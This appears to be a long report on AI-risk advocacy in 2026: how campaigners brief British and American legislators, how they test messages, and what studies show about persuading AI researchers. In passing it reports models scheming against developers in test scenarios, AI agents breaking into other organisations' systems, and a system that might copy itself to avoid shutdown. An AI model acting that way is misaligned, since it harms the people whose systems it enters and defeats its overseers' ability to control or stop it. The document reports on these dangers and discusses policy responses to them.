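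In November, Amodei (2026) answered part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, and he outlined a law that would require them, along with risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. If such a law passed, his motives would matter much less, because inspectors could catch a company that was bluffing.

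He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so an advocate who quotes him in support of a worldwide halt should tell the listener that he opposes one. An advocate who cites the employees' letter should likewise explain that its signatories asked for the means to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. Insiders know their own systems better than outsiders do, but they are guessing about superintelligence like everyone else.

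### Testing for fear and testing for understanding

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, accuses campaigners of testing words for their power to alarm people. Campaigners do test words. Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages on 1,063 respondents and published the results, and even MIRI, which objects to manipulating audiences, has tried out testing services. Whether such testing is manipulative depends largely on what they are trying to measure.

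Suppose campaigners are considering the sentence "AI could kill everyone." To test whether people understand it, they would ask them to restate the claim in their own words, explain how the deaths might happen and say how sure the speaker seems. If many people describe a robot that hates humans, or think all scientists expect this to happen, the sentence has failed even if it frightened them. To test for fear, the campaigners would ask only how worried people felt and keep the version that scored highest, which after a few rounds would probably say "will" instead of "could".

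Much of the testing that advocates do doesn't separate clear messages from frightening ones. García Martínez recommends keeping about 80 per cent of a pitch the same and experimenting with the rest, while paying attention to what "resonates". An idea can resonate because it is clear or because it is frightening. But most of her advice is about clarity. She tells advocates to replace jargon such as "frontier systems", to explain how AI works before saying that it might scheme, and to correct the belief that a scheming system must be conscious or evil. She also wants lawmakers to be able to explain their support to constituents in their own words, which they couldn't do if they were frightened but confused.

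The published results don't suggest that campaigners have been looking for the most frightening words. After their test, Trippenbach and colleagues moved away from talking about extinction and towards jobs and children. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also suggest that alarming text has a fairly modest effect, though their headlines weren't chosen to be as frightening as possible.

A campaign can protect itself by publishing its questions and every wording it tried, including the ones it rejected. It should also be willing to drop a sentence that wins support by misleading people.

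### Whether warnings make the danger worse

Someone who hears that AI could overpower humanity may conclude that their own side should build it first. Amodei's career is close to an example of this. In his November essay, he says concern about the risks shaped the thinking behind Anthropic's founding. He and his colleagues hoped to build AI carefully and draw other companies towards safer practices. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes the company's record has vindicated the strategy, but nobody can check what would have happened without Anthropic.

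Much of the reaction to Amodei's September essay was also about winning. Donald Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Amodei had invited some of this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted to keep advanced chips from China and argued that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States.

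But both governments were competing long before he wrote, so their replies don't show that the warning made them race harder. In the same month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Advocates who fear encouraging a race can point out that a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it can't control.

People might also give up when they hear that AI may kill everyone. García Martínez has met parliamentarians who said that nobody had managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet, so nobody could hope to manage something as powerful as AI. She answers that this is why they should act now, because nobody can uninvent a technology after its release. She doesn't say how often she heard this argument or whether her answer changed anyone's mind.

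In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on other frightening messages, many of them about health. They found that these messages generally moved attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction, and worked better when they told people what they could do. A smoker can respond to a warning by quitting, but nobody can protect themselves from superintelligence by acting alone, so it is more important for an advocate to end with a request that the listener can carry out and that could plausibly help.

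Advocates and critics rely mostly on anecdotes when they argue about whether warnings about AI backfire. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about signing a petition and about support for AI policies, which bears on fatalism, but their article concentrates on distraction. A researcher could ask people a few weeks after they hear a warning whether they think anyone can still prevent the outcome, and whether they have done anything about it. It would be harder to study whether warnings encourage an AI race, since officials seldom say which argument persuaded them to spend money on AI.

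## Preparing to brief legislators, and whether the word "extinction" costs support

Most legislators know little about AI and have no time to study it. García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of the British parliamentarians she briefed for ControlAI were only somewhat familiar with the subject, usually from asking a chatbot for help with a simple task such as writing a speech. She published accounts of these briefings in May 2025 and February 2026, with advice ranging from how to write the first email to what to wear. Her results can't prove that politicians don't mind the word "extinction", although some advocates cite them as proof.

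### Getting the meeting

García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI, but this was slow and there were few of them. She then wrote to parliamentarians she had no connection with, and more agreed to meet than she expected. An MP usually has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. A 45-minute briefing gave these parliamentarians information their own offices couldn't provide and a chance to ask "silly questions".

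She follows up relentlessly when nobody replies, because an overloaded office often deals with whatever is at the top of its inbox. She says that nobody has been angry and some people have thanked her, though anyone she annoyed may have kept ignoring her. She ends each meeting by asking which colleagues might be interested, and asks for an introduction if she has trouble reaching them.

ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament, and its first few supporters were the hardest to win. García Martínez says the number grew steadily from about ten to 40 or 50, and that supporters then began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to get. By then, more constituents were also emailing their MPs through ControlAI's website. A new group's first few months will therefore probably go worse than ControlAI's totals suggest.

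### Researching the member

Before a meeting, García Martínez looks up the parliamentarian's work on AI, their role in their party and the campaigns they lead. She can search Hansard, the official record of debates, by keyword for anything they have said in Parliament. Party mattered less than whether a member had a background in computer science, had worked on environmental problems that need many people to cooperate, or had a child in the tech industry, although she would have expected Conservative and Labour members to need different approaches. She can use this research to choose examples, but it doesn't change what she says about the danger.

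Two people from ControlAI attend most meetings. One can put the parliamentarian at ease while the other keeps the explanation clear. They can also divide the talking and watching between them. García Martínez notices when a parliamentarian writes something down, which often means the point interested them. She takes her own notes calmly, because she once made someone uneasy by scribbling frantically.

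She once declined an MP's offer of coffee because the queue was long and the meeting was already late. Her colleague accepted, and explained afterwards that visitors who rush through their talking points seem to want only a sale. She also tells advocates to wear a suit, speak slowly and think about what is in their bags, having seen security stop a man carrying a can of chickpeas.

She tries out new arguments on staffers, who ask more questions than parliamentarians do and admit when something confuses them. Parliamentarians are too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time, so she judges each meeting by whether they support the campaign, introduce a colleague or offer to sponsor an event.

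*Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) offers similar material for American advocates to download: a four-page briefing to leave with the office and a one-page *Meeting Cheat Sheet* for the advocate to keep. The sheet divides a half-hour meeting into two minutes for thanks and introductions, five on who is worried, seven on how companies build AI, eight on solutions, and eight for questions and the ask.

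The timetable is useful, but several claims on the sheet have changed as advocates repeated them. Torres calls ControlAI's 140 briefings "congressional", but they all took place in the United Kingdom. He lists one in three people taking a public stance as a lesson of all 140, but García Martínez reported that figure for roughly the first 70. He also tells advocates, without a source, that experts put the risk at 10 to 50 per cent and that "even the floor is 10%", but some researchers put it far lower. His claim that AI's creators understand about 3 per cent of it comes from a podcast in which Dario Amodei qualified the figure with "maybe". A staffer can check any of these claims in a few minutes, so advocates should trace every number to its source before using it.

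### Opening with other people's names

García Martínez begins by quoting the 2023 extinction statement and showing the parliamentarian who signed it, rather than asserting the risk herself. An advocate who says "AI poses an extinction risk" will probably be asked "How so?", and she doesn't think a policy adviser from a campaign group has the authority to answer convincingly. Some parliamentarians remark on a name they recognise, such as Bill Gates. She says that the list surprised her too and that she asked herself what was driving the concern, which leads into her explanation of how companies develop AI.

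This argument from authority works well for getting a busy person's attention. A legislator can't check the technical claims, but when people who know a field well say it might produce something that kills everyone, that is a good reason to spend half an hour finding out why. The argument doesn't establish how likely the danger is or what Parliament should do about it, though, and the signatories disagree about both. Amodei, for example, opposes the worldwide ban that ControlAI now wants.

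ControlAI has overstated what the experts said. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, has the headline "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The experts signed a statement that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside nuclear war, which doesn't mean that the two risks are equally large.

García Martínez also quotes government officials, including Peter Kyle, who told the Munich Security Conference in 2025, when he was Britain's technology secretary, that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Kyle is probably a better authority to cite to a nervous Labour MP than a computer scientist, because the MP can agree with him without departing from the party line.

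### The comparison with bridges, drugs and aircraft

After the names, García Martínez can ask why AI companies should face weaker rules than other dangerous industries. She sets out the argument in three steps:

1. AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors.
2. High-risk sectors have to meet strict safety standards.
3. Therefore, AI should have to meet strict safety standards too.

Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, drug companies must complete several phases of trials, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. Anyone who rejects similar requirements for AI has to argue that these standards are excessive or that AI is too different to compare. Few people want laxer rules for aircraft, so the disagreement is usually about whether AI is similar enough.

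The comparison is weakest on testing. Engineers know how to calculate a bridge's load, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a superintelligent system would stay under control. A rule requiring companies to prove such a system safe first could therefore amount to a ban. García Martínez would welcome that, because she believes nobody can develop superintelligence safely. But an MP who thinks they are agreeing to something like a crash test should know that the rule could have this effect.

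She keeps the examples short. A parliamentarian who knows a lot about bridges may happily spend the rest of the meeting on bridges.

### Explaining the danger and finding the doubt

Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive people or resist shutdown. García Martínez explains this with a line that they can remember and repeat to constituents, "AI is grown, not built", which she took from *The Compendium*, a 2024 text on AI risk. She also tells them that companies are developing agents, which act with little human instruction, as well as tools. As evidence in 2025, she used an experiment by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, which found that leading models could scheme against their developers in test scenarios. She recommended Apollo's two-minute video and often referred to a Times article about the work,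 but she advises replacing such examples as better ones appear.

A memorable line can also be hard to defend. Torres suggests saying that a restaurant owner has more legal obligations than an AI developer. A staffer could ask how anyone counted the obligations, or point out that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI. His plainer statement that the United States has no federal safety requirements for developing AI would be easier to defend.

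Some doubts come up only if the advocate asks. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Someone who believes that will find the rest of the briefing absurd. After hearing about the risks, a parliamentarian said that a company's board would stop any unacceptable project because that is its job. When people say only that something "won't happen", García Martínez asks questions until she finds the belief behind the remark, then gently challenges it.

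She keeps about four-fifths of the pitch the same so it improves with practice, and uses the rest to try new examples. She doesn't rewrite it around the week's news, because most questions it raises soon pass. When someone criticises part of the pitch, she considers how many people have said the same and how much the point matters to her. She will drop a minor example after a complaint or two, but needs far more evidence to change her main message. This stops a few early critics from diluting the campaign, but it also makes the main message hard to disprove, since she doesn't say how many refusals would have persuaded her to drop the word "extinction".

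### Thirty minutes with an MP

Suppose two advocates have half an hour with a Labour MP who is not a minister. Hansard shows she has spoken several times about a computer failure at her local hospital. The advocates want her to sign ControlAI's statement in support of binding regulation of the most powerful AI.

They spend the first three minutes asking about the hospital and explaining why they have come. One of them says, "Some of the people building AI think it could kill everyone. We'd like to explain why, and then ask whether you'd support a public statement." Mentioning the request this early helps. A parliamentarian once interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then, she has tried to mention the next steps sooner.

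For the next five minutes, they show her the signatories of the 2023 statement and say that these people disagree about how large the risk is and what to do about it. They then explain how companies train AI, starting with what she already knows: "When the hospital's system failed, engineers could at least read the code to find the fault. Nobody can read an AI model that way, including the company that made it." They finish with one recent example of a model doing something its developers didn't want.

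The MP says that no company's directors would let it build something that dangerous. One advocate asks her whether boards have always prevented harm in the organisations she has dealt with, and she will probably say no. The advocate can add that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and he was back within five days. Torres describes this as a board that "tried to slow down", but the directors' stated reason was that Altman hadn't been consistently candid with them. The advocate doesn't need Torres's stronger claim, because the episode already shows that directors can fail to control their own company. Directors also can't stop a danger that their engineers haven't noticed.

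She then asks what Britain could achieve if American or Chinese companies carried on regardless. The advocate should concede most of the point: "You're right that a British law wouldn't protect us from a system built in California. It would cover what companies do here, and it would give ministers something to take to other governments." If she asks why China would agree, the advocate can answer that no government gains from a system it can't control, and that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons. But checking what companies are training in their data centres is harder than counting missiles. An advocate who doesn't know how such checks would work should admit it and offer to send her something by someone who does. García Martínez finds that parliamentarians trust people who say when a question is outside their expertise.

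With eight minutes left, they ask her to sign. If she wants to think about it, they ask her to put a written question to the minister about what the government plans to do if people lose control of an AI system, and to suggest a colleague they should meet. Doing either is easier than signing and would show whether she was interested or just polite. Torres gives American advocates three requests of very different sizes: a classified briefing from the intelligence agencies, a ban on superintelligence through national-security powers, and an international treaty. The briefing is the best place to start, since an office could request it that week.

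### How many parliamentarians signed

In ControlAI's four-sentence statement, the signatories say that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company executives have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They say that specialised AI boosts growth and public services, but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

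By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed over 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had supported the statement. By February 2026, she had given 140 introductory briefings, and over 100 parliamentarians had signed. The share of briefed parliamentarians who signed can't be calculated from these totals, because 14 of the briefings had only staff present and some parliamentarians signed without a briefing.

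Better figures come from people close to ControlAI. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, posting on LessWrong as Andrea (2026), said in March that about half the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support the campaign. On the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author give 48.5 per cent, using data up to 5 May 2026. They counted only politicians who weren't already supporters, and left out anyone who signed without a meeting. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found and that works with ControlAI. They declare this conflict of interest, and much of their data came from ControlAI.

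| Date | Briefings or meetings | Supporters | Share who signed after a briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | over 70 parliamentarians | not given | 1 in 3 |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings, 126 with a parliamentarian present | over 100 | not given |
| May 2026 | over 160 meetings | 125 | 48.5% |

If the rate was already about 48.5 per cent in February, roughly 60 of the 126 parliamentarians would have signed after a briefing, and at least 40 supporters would have joined some other way. This is a rough estimate, but it fits García Martínez's account of support spreading between colleagues. The same process may explain why the rate rose from one in three, since signing is less risky after 50 others have done it. She might also have become better at giving the briefing, and AI was in the news more. The rate covers only people who agreed to meet, who were probably more open to the subject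 than those who ignored her emails.

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient. They estimate that it had about three people working on Parliament. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians. But the ranking depends on whom they count. ControlAI's 125 supporters include 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and the rest are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. That leaves about 46 MPs in 16 months. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, won 87 MPs in about a year, so it recruited MPs roughly two and a half times as fast. It also had a sympathetic press and a cause that most of the public already supported, while ControlAI had neither. The assessment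 starts the clock in December 2024, although García Martínez says that she began asking parliamentarians to support the statement that September.

### What the signatures show about "extinction"

When ControlAI showed a draft to staffers and MPs, they told García Martínez that "nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it". At times she believed them, but they were wrong. People who work in Parliament can badly misjudge what their colleagues will sign, so a campaign shouldn't drop its main point because a few of them advise it to.

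But the signatures don't show that the word "extinction" lost no support, partly because of how ControlAI used it. A parliamentarian who signs agrees that scientists and executives have called reducing the risk of extinction a priority, which anyone can verify. The only danger signatories themselves assert is to national and global security. Miotti describes them as a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a national-security threat, which fits the text. lgonza's description of a statement "recognising AI extinction risk" goes slightly further than the text does.

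The request was also fairly easy to accept. The statement doesn't mention a ban. Labour had already promised binding regulation, so a Labour MP could sign without rebelling, and a Conservative could sign to point out that the government hadn't kept its word.

ControlAI also didn't offer any parliamentarians a version without "extinction", so nobody knows whether a milder text would have attracted 60 supporters or 200. It could have tested this by assigning versions at random, but with the 126 parliamentarians split into two equal groups, it could reliably have detected only a gap of about 25 percentage points or more. It would be more practical to vary the wording of the first email to all members of both Houses and count how many accept a meeting. ControlAI might refuse even this, because it believes in giving everyone the same message and members could compare their emails.

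In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, made a much bigger commitment. They signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on building superintelligence, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so the letter can't show how much the briefings had achieved by themselves, or how much the word "extinction" helped or hurt.

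Even ControlAI, which is known for plain speaking and names extinction in its briefings, presents the danger as a matter of national security when it writes law. It drafted the bill that the 70 were supporting. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" by neutralising or getting around the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The definition doesn't mention extinction.

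### From signatures to legislation

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, one of them on an international moratorium. In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who supports ControlAI's campaign, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He drafted it with ControlAI's help, and it would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise using it, but could have challenged an order in the High Court. Eleven MPs from several parties backed the proposal.

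The Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June, according to UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the Lords, and the government rejected it. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there wouldn't stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026).

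Sobel introduced the superintelligence bill on 8 September, and Parliament set its second reading for 13 November. The government said the bill wasn't the right approach. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes this one as unlikely to get much further.

In October, ministers took a different approach and proposed their own amendment to the cyber bill. It would help the government find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it would also give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. The summer's incidents are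 probably the main reason for the amendment, though Sobel had put emergency powers before Parliament four months earlier.

ControlAI concentrated on ordinary MPs and peers, which may explain why it had more success collecting signatures than changing the law. These legislators can force a debate but can't usually pass a bill that ministers oppose. lgonza and the co-author searched government records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, while ControlAI had about one.

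### Congress before and after the summer of 2026

ControlAI asks for more in Washington than it did in London. Since mid-2025, it has briefed over 100 people in Congress, most of them staff, on the need to prohibit superintelligence worldwide. It says it won't support policies that fail to address the extinction risk, such as a moratorium on data centres. According to lgonza, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices in about nine months. ControlAI hasn't published an American conversion rate, so it's unclear whether the harder request wins fewer supporters.

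House members were already anxious before the incidents. At a roundtable in April 2026, they asked about fake pornography, AI systems that might refuse military orders, and federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but supported more federal funding for safety research (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026).

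By September, members of Congress were asking for specifics. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face and the company's response, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a closed briefing with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the attack. Representative Ted Lieu asked for a federal law requiring a kill switch, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. House Democrats discussed a select committee that could compel companies to give evidence.

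Some Republicans also became more open to regulation. Ted Cruz, who had warned that regulation would put America behind China, was negotiating a safety bill with fellow Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. People familiar with the talks said the main reason was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. Congress learned of his warning and the incidents within weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell how much effect either would have had alone.

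Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in late September to ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Both bills were still in committee after the midterms, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). ControlAI advised on the legislation, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report. But Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* describes a narrower draft that ControlAI has shared with offices in both parties. That draft would ban superintelligence and let other AI development continue.

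Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was one of the House bill's original sponsors. At the April roundtable, she had asked about AI in the war with Iran, AI's energy use and the climate. The day after Democrats won both chambers in November, she called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

Advocates who brief Congress now need to know what the agents did, what their instructions were and how the companies stopped them. They should also prepare for members who think a kill switch would solve the problem. In July, Republicans and Democrats sponsored a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their increasingly autonomous systems. An advocate can support the bill and still explain that a kill switch only helps if someone notices the danger in time, and that a more capable system might copy itself elsewhere before it is shut down.

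## Preparing to talk with AI researchers and other informed sceptics

An AI researcher can read Geoffrey Hinton's arguments directly and probably knows respected colleagues who reject them. Opening with a list of famous names works well in Parliament, but it may only make a researcher suspect that the advocate has no better argument.

Researchers can also check technical claims. After Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, published *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), a reader asked for the source of his claim that language models already had access to millions of machines and could act on them. Hobbhahn admitted that it was probably an overstatement. An advocate who makes such a mistake when first meeting a professor may not get a second conversation.

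Many researchers have heard the case for AI risk before and can say exactly where they think it fails. An advocate needs to learn their objections before answering. The *AI Risk Discussions* website has 83 transcripts of AI researchers responding to the main arguments, and reading a few is probably the quickest way to prepare.

### What advocates learned in 2022

The transcripts come from Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates selected 92 of them through papers submitted to two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the other five through recommendations.

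Each researcher heard two arguments. The first is that a highly intelligent system will pursue something its designers didn't intend, because nobody knows how to translate human wishes precisely into something a machine can optimise. For example, someone might tell an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. The second argument is that such a system will have an incentive to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve its goal once it is off.

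Of the researchers who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the interview and 40 never did. Doubters said that engineers would solve the problem during normal development, or that testing would catch faults before release. Some pointed out that people's aims also conflict and that the world copes with this.

Gates emailed 86 of the researchers five or six months later and 82 replied, according to Gates's *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*. Of those who replied, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. This is impressive for a single conversation, but the question about beliefs allowed only yes or no, so a researcher who had become more certain that the worry was silly could also have answered yes.

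It was hard to predict whom the interview would affect, but the best indicator was people's answers when asked at the end whether they had changed their mind about anything. These answers correlated fairly well (0.49) with whether they reported a lasting effect months later. Neither a researcher's sympathy for the arguments nor their view of when advanced AI would arrive predicted a lasting effect. None of those who later did something new at work had said during the interview that they would be interested in alignment research. An advocate can also ask at the end whether the person has changed their mind about anything, and should trust the answer more than how friendly the conversation felt.

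Hobbhahn talked to roughly 100 to 200 academics, mostly doctoral students, in settings from brief chats beside a poster to invited talks. Most were more open than he had expected. They lost interest when he began with extinction, and paid more attention when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see why a model produces a particular output. They took papers seriously but tended to ignore blog posts. They also found it much easier to believe that a government would use AI for surveillance than that an AI system would cause unintended harm.

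He first tried to convert people but came to think this was a mistake. Hardly anyone changes their research after one conversation, and people who feel they are being sold something stop asking questions. He decided instead to explain why some people work on AI safety, then suggest a problem close to the listener's own work. For example, someone who trains systems through rewards could study how to specify those rewards better. He warned that some people prefer to relabel their existing work as safety research, and admitted that he had once done this.

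Gates and Burns tried to measure researchers' preferences more directly in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). They chose authors at random from three 2021 machine-learning conferences and asked them to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. About 28 people rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it. Participants preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers, and Jacob Steinhardt's *More is Different for AI* came first. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI came last, although both are popular among people who already worry about AI. Participants said they wanted empirical evidence and disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk.

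The study can't show which of these features mattered. Everyone went through the material in the same order, with the authors' names attached, and the least popular pieces were also the most direct about catastrophe. One of the most popular was a talk by Gates. A reader calculated that the difference in popularity between Steinhardt's piece and Gates's talk could easily be chance (p = 0.29), though the gap between the top and bottom of the list was larger. The study also measured whether researchers liked a piece, but not whether it changed their estimate of the danger.

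Advocates can learn even less about researchers from the AI Safety Arguments Competition, held in the spring of 2022. It offered $20,000 in prizes for paragraphs and one-liners that would persuade policymakers, technology executives or machine-learning researchers. One reader objected that it paid people to write convincing arguments for only one side. The organisers had required that entries not be misleading, and had planned to test them on each audience. The Center for AI Safety announced the results that August. It had received over 800 entries, from which its staff and 29 volunteers selected roughly the best tenth, but it reported no tests on any of the intended audiences. The winning entries therefore show what people in or near the field found persuasive, which Gates and Burns's results suggest is a poor guide to what researchers like.

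In both Gates's work and Hobbhahn's, researchers respond better to a technical problem than to a general warning, and those who are interested want to know what they could do with the skills they have. People who don't expect advanced AI to arrive at all also rarely worry about it. But these sources aren't fully independent, since Gates and Burns cite Hobbhahn and expected a similar result.

Hobbhahn's impression that senior academics are more dismissive is much less certain. He had talked to only a handful of professors, and Gates found almost the opposite: researchers who rejected the arguments had less-cited work on average, and age made little difference. Hobbhahn's advice to explain instead of trying to convince also rests on his own impressions, although it takes little effort to follow.

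Soares would worry that an advocate who starts with a technical problem is hiding the real concern. One of Hobbhahn's readers similarly argued that people would keep confusing AI safety with self-driving cars if nobody mentioned extinction. Hobbhahn replied that he objected only to starting with extinction, and that many of his conversations reached it after half an hour. In the post, though, he had said it was easier not to mention extinction unless someone asked. Leaving it out is also less practical now than in 2022, because almost every researcher has since heard the claim that AI could cause human extinction and will wonder whether the advocate believes it.

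### Where the sceptics and the worried part

Another reader complained that Gates and Burns seemed to assume the arguments were right and only needed better presentation. The reader thought it would be more useful to learn why knowledgeable people reject the arguments. Koçak and colleagues come closest to doing this on a large scale in their study of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast.

They treat an opinion as a conclusion at the end of a chain of premises. A premise can be a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. Two language models separately extracted these chains from summaries of what each guest said, and a third combined the results. For existential risk, this produced 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The models then compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, apart from pairs by the same speaker,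 and found a contradiction in 82 per cent of the pairs.

Where two chains conflicted, the models searched for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. The table compares how often guests made each kind of claim with how often it was the root of a disagreement. Definitions account for the small remainder. The examples come from Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist.

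| Kind of claim | Example | Share of claims | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | Many well-behaved AI systems could make another system's failure recoverable | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | People have always developed countermeasures to new technology | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Extinction is unacceptable (both men agree) | 16.6% | 11.1% |

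LeCun argues that personal AI assistants will block manipulation as spam filters block junk mail, and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to gain a decisive lead. Yampolskiy answers that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, and that humanity gets no second chance after an existential failure.

LeCun says the risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy says that nobody can guarantee safety forever. Someone could accept both conclusions, as most people do with air travel, even though the models classified them as contradictory. An advocate doesn't need a claim as strong as Yampolskiy's, and will find it easier to defend the view that companies can't yet show that their most capable systems will stay under control.

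Guests in the study stated 95 per cent of their forecasts openly, but left about a third of their causal claims unsaid. This suggests that a researcher will readily say that superintelligence is decades away or will arrive gradually, but that the advocate will often have to ask why this would make it safe. The two sides disagree most about the answer to that question. Pessimistic conclusions also rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, so the worried side has more steps to defend.

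The argument will probably change if advocates lead with a different harm. When guests disagreed about jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. Disagreements about AI companions involved values much more often. For example, evidence that a chatbot reduces loneliness won't persuade someone who thinks only a human friend counts.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation. This supports the extraction but not the later steps, which used the models to identify clashes between claims and label some of them as roots. Koçak and colleagues also acknowledge that the reasons people give in public may differ from the ones that formed their opinions.

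### Eight weeks of argument

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week debate between two groups who disagreed strongly about AI. Unlike most of the podcast guests, the participants argued with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, organised the debate in April and May 2023.

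Each group had 11 members. The sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) and two experts on AI or its risks. The concerned group were all experts, and the institute found them through the wider effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project. Both groups read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

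At the start of the debate, the median sceptic gave a 0.1 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25 per cent. At the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

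The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so they weren't simply misunderstanding each other. They also largely agreed about how capable AI would become, with the median forecaster on each side giving a roughly 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. Yet their estimates of the chance that AI would lead to catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. They disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people in everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond.

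More general disagreements lay behind these. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and said they would pay more attention to a demonstration.

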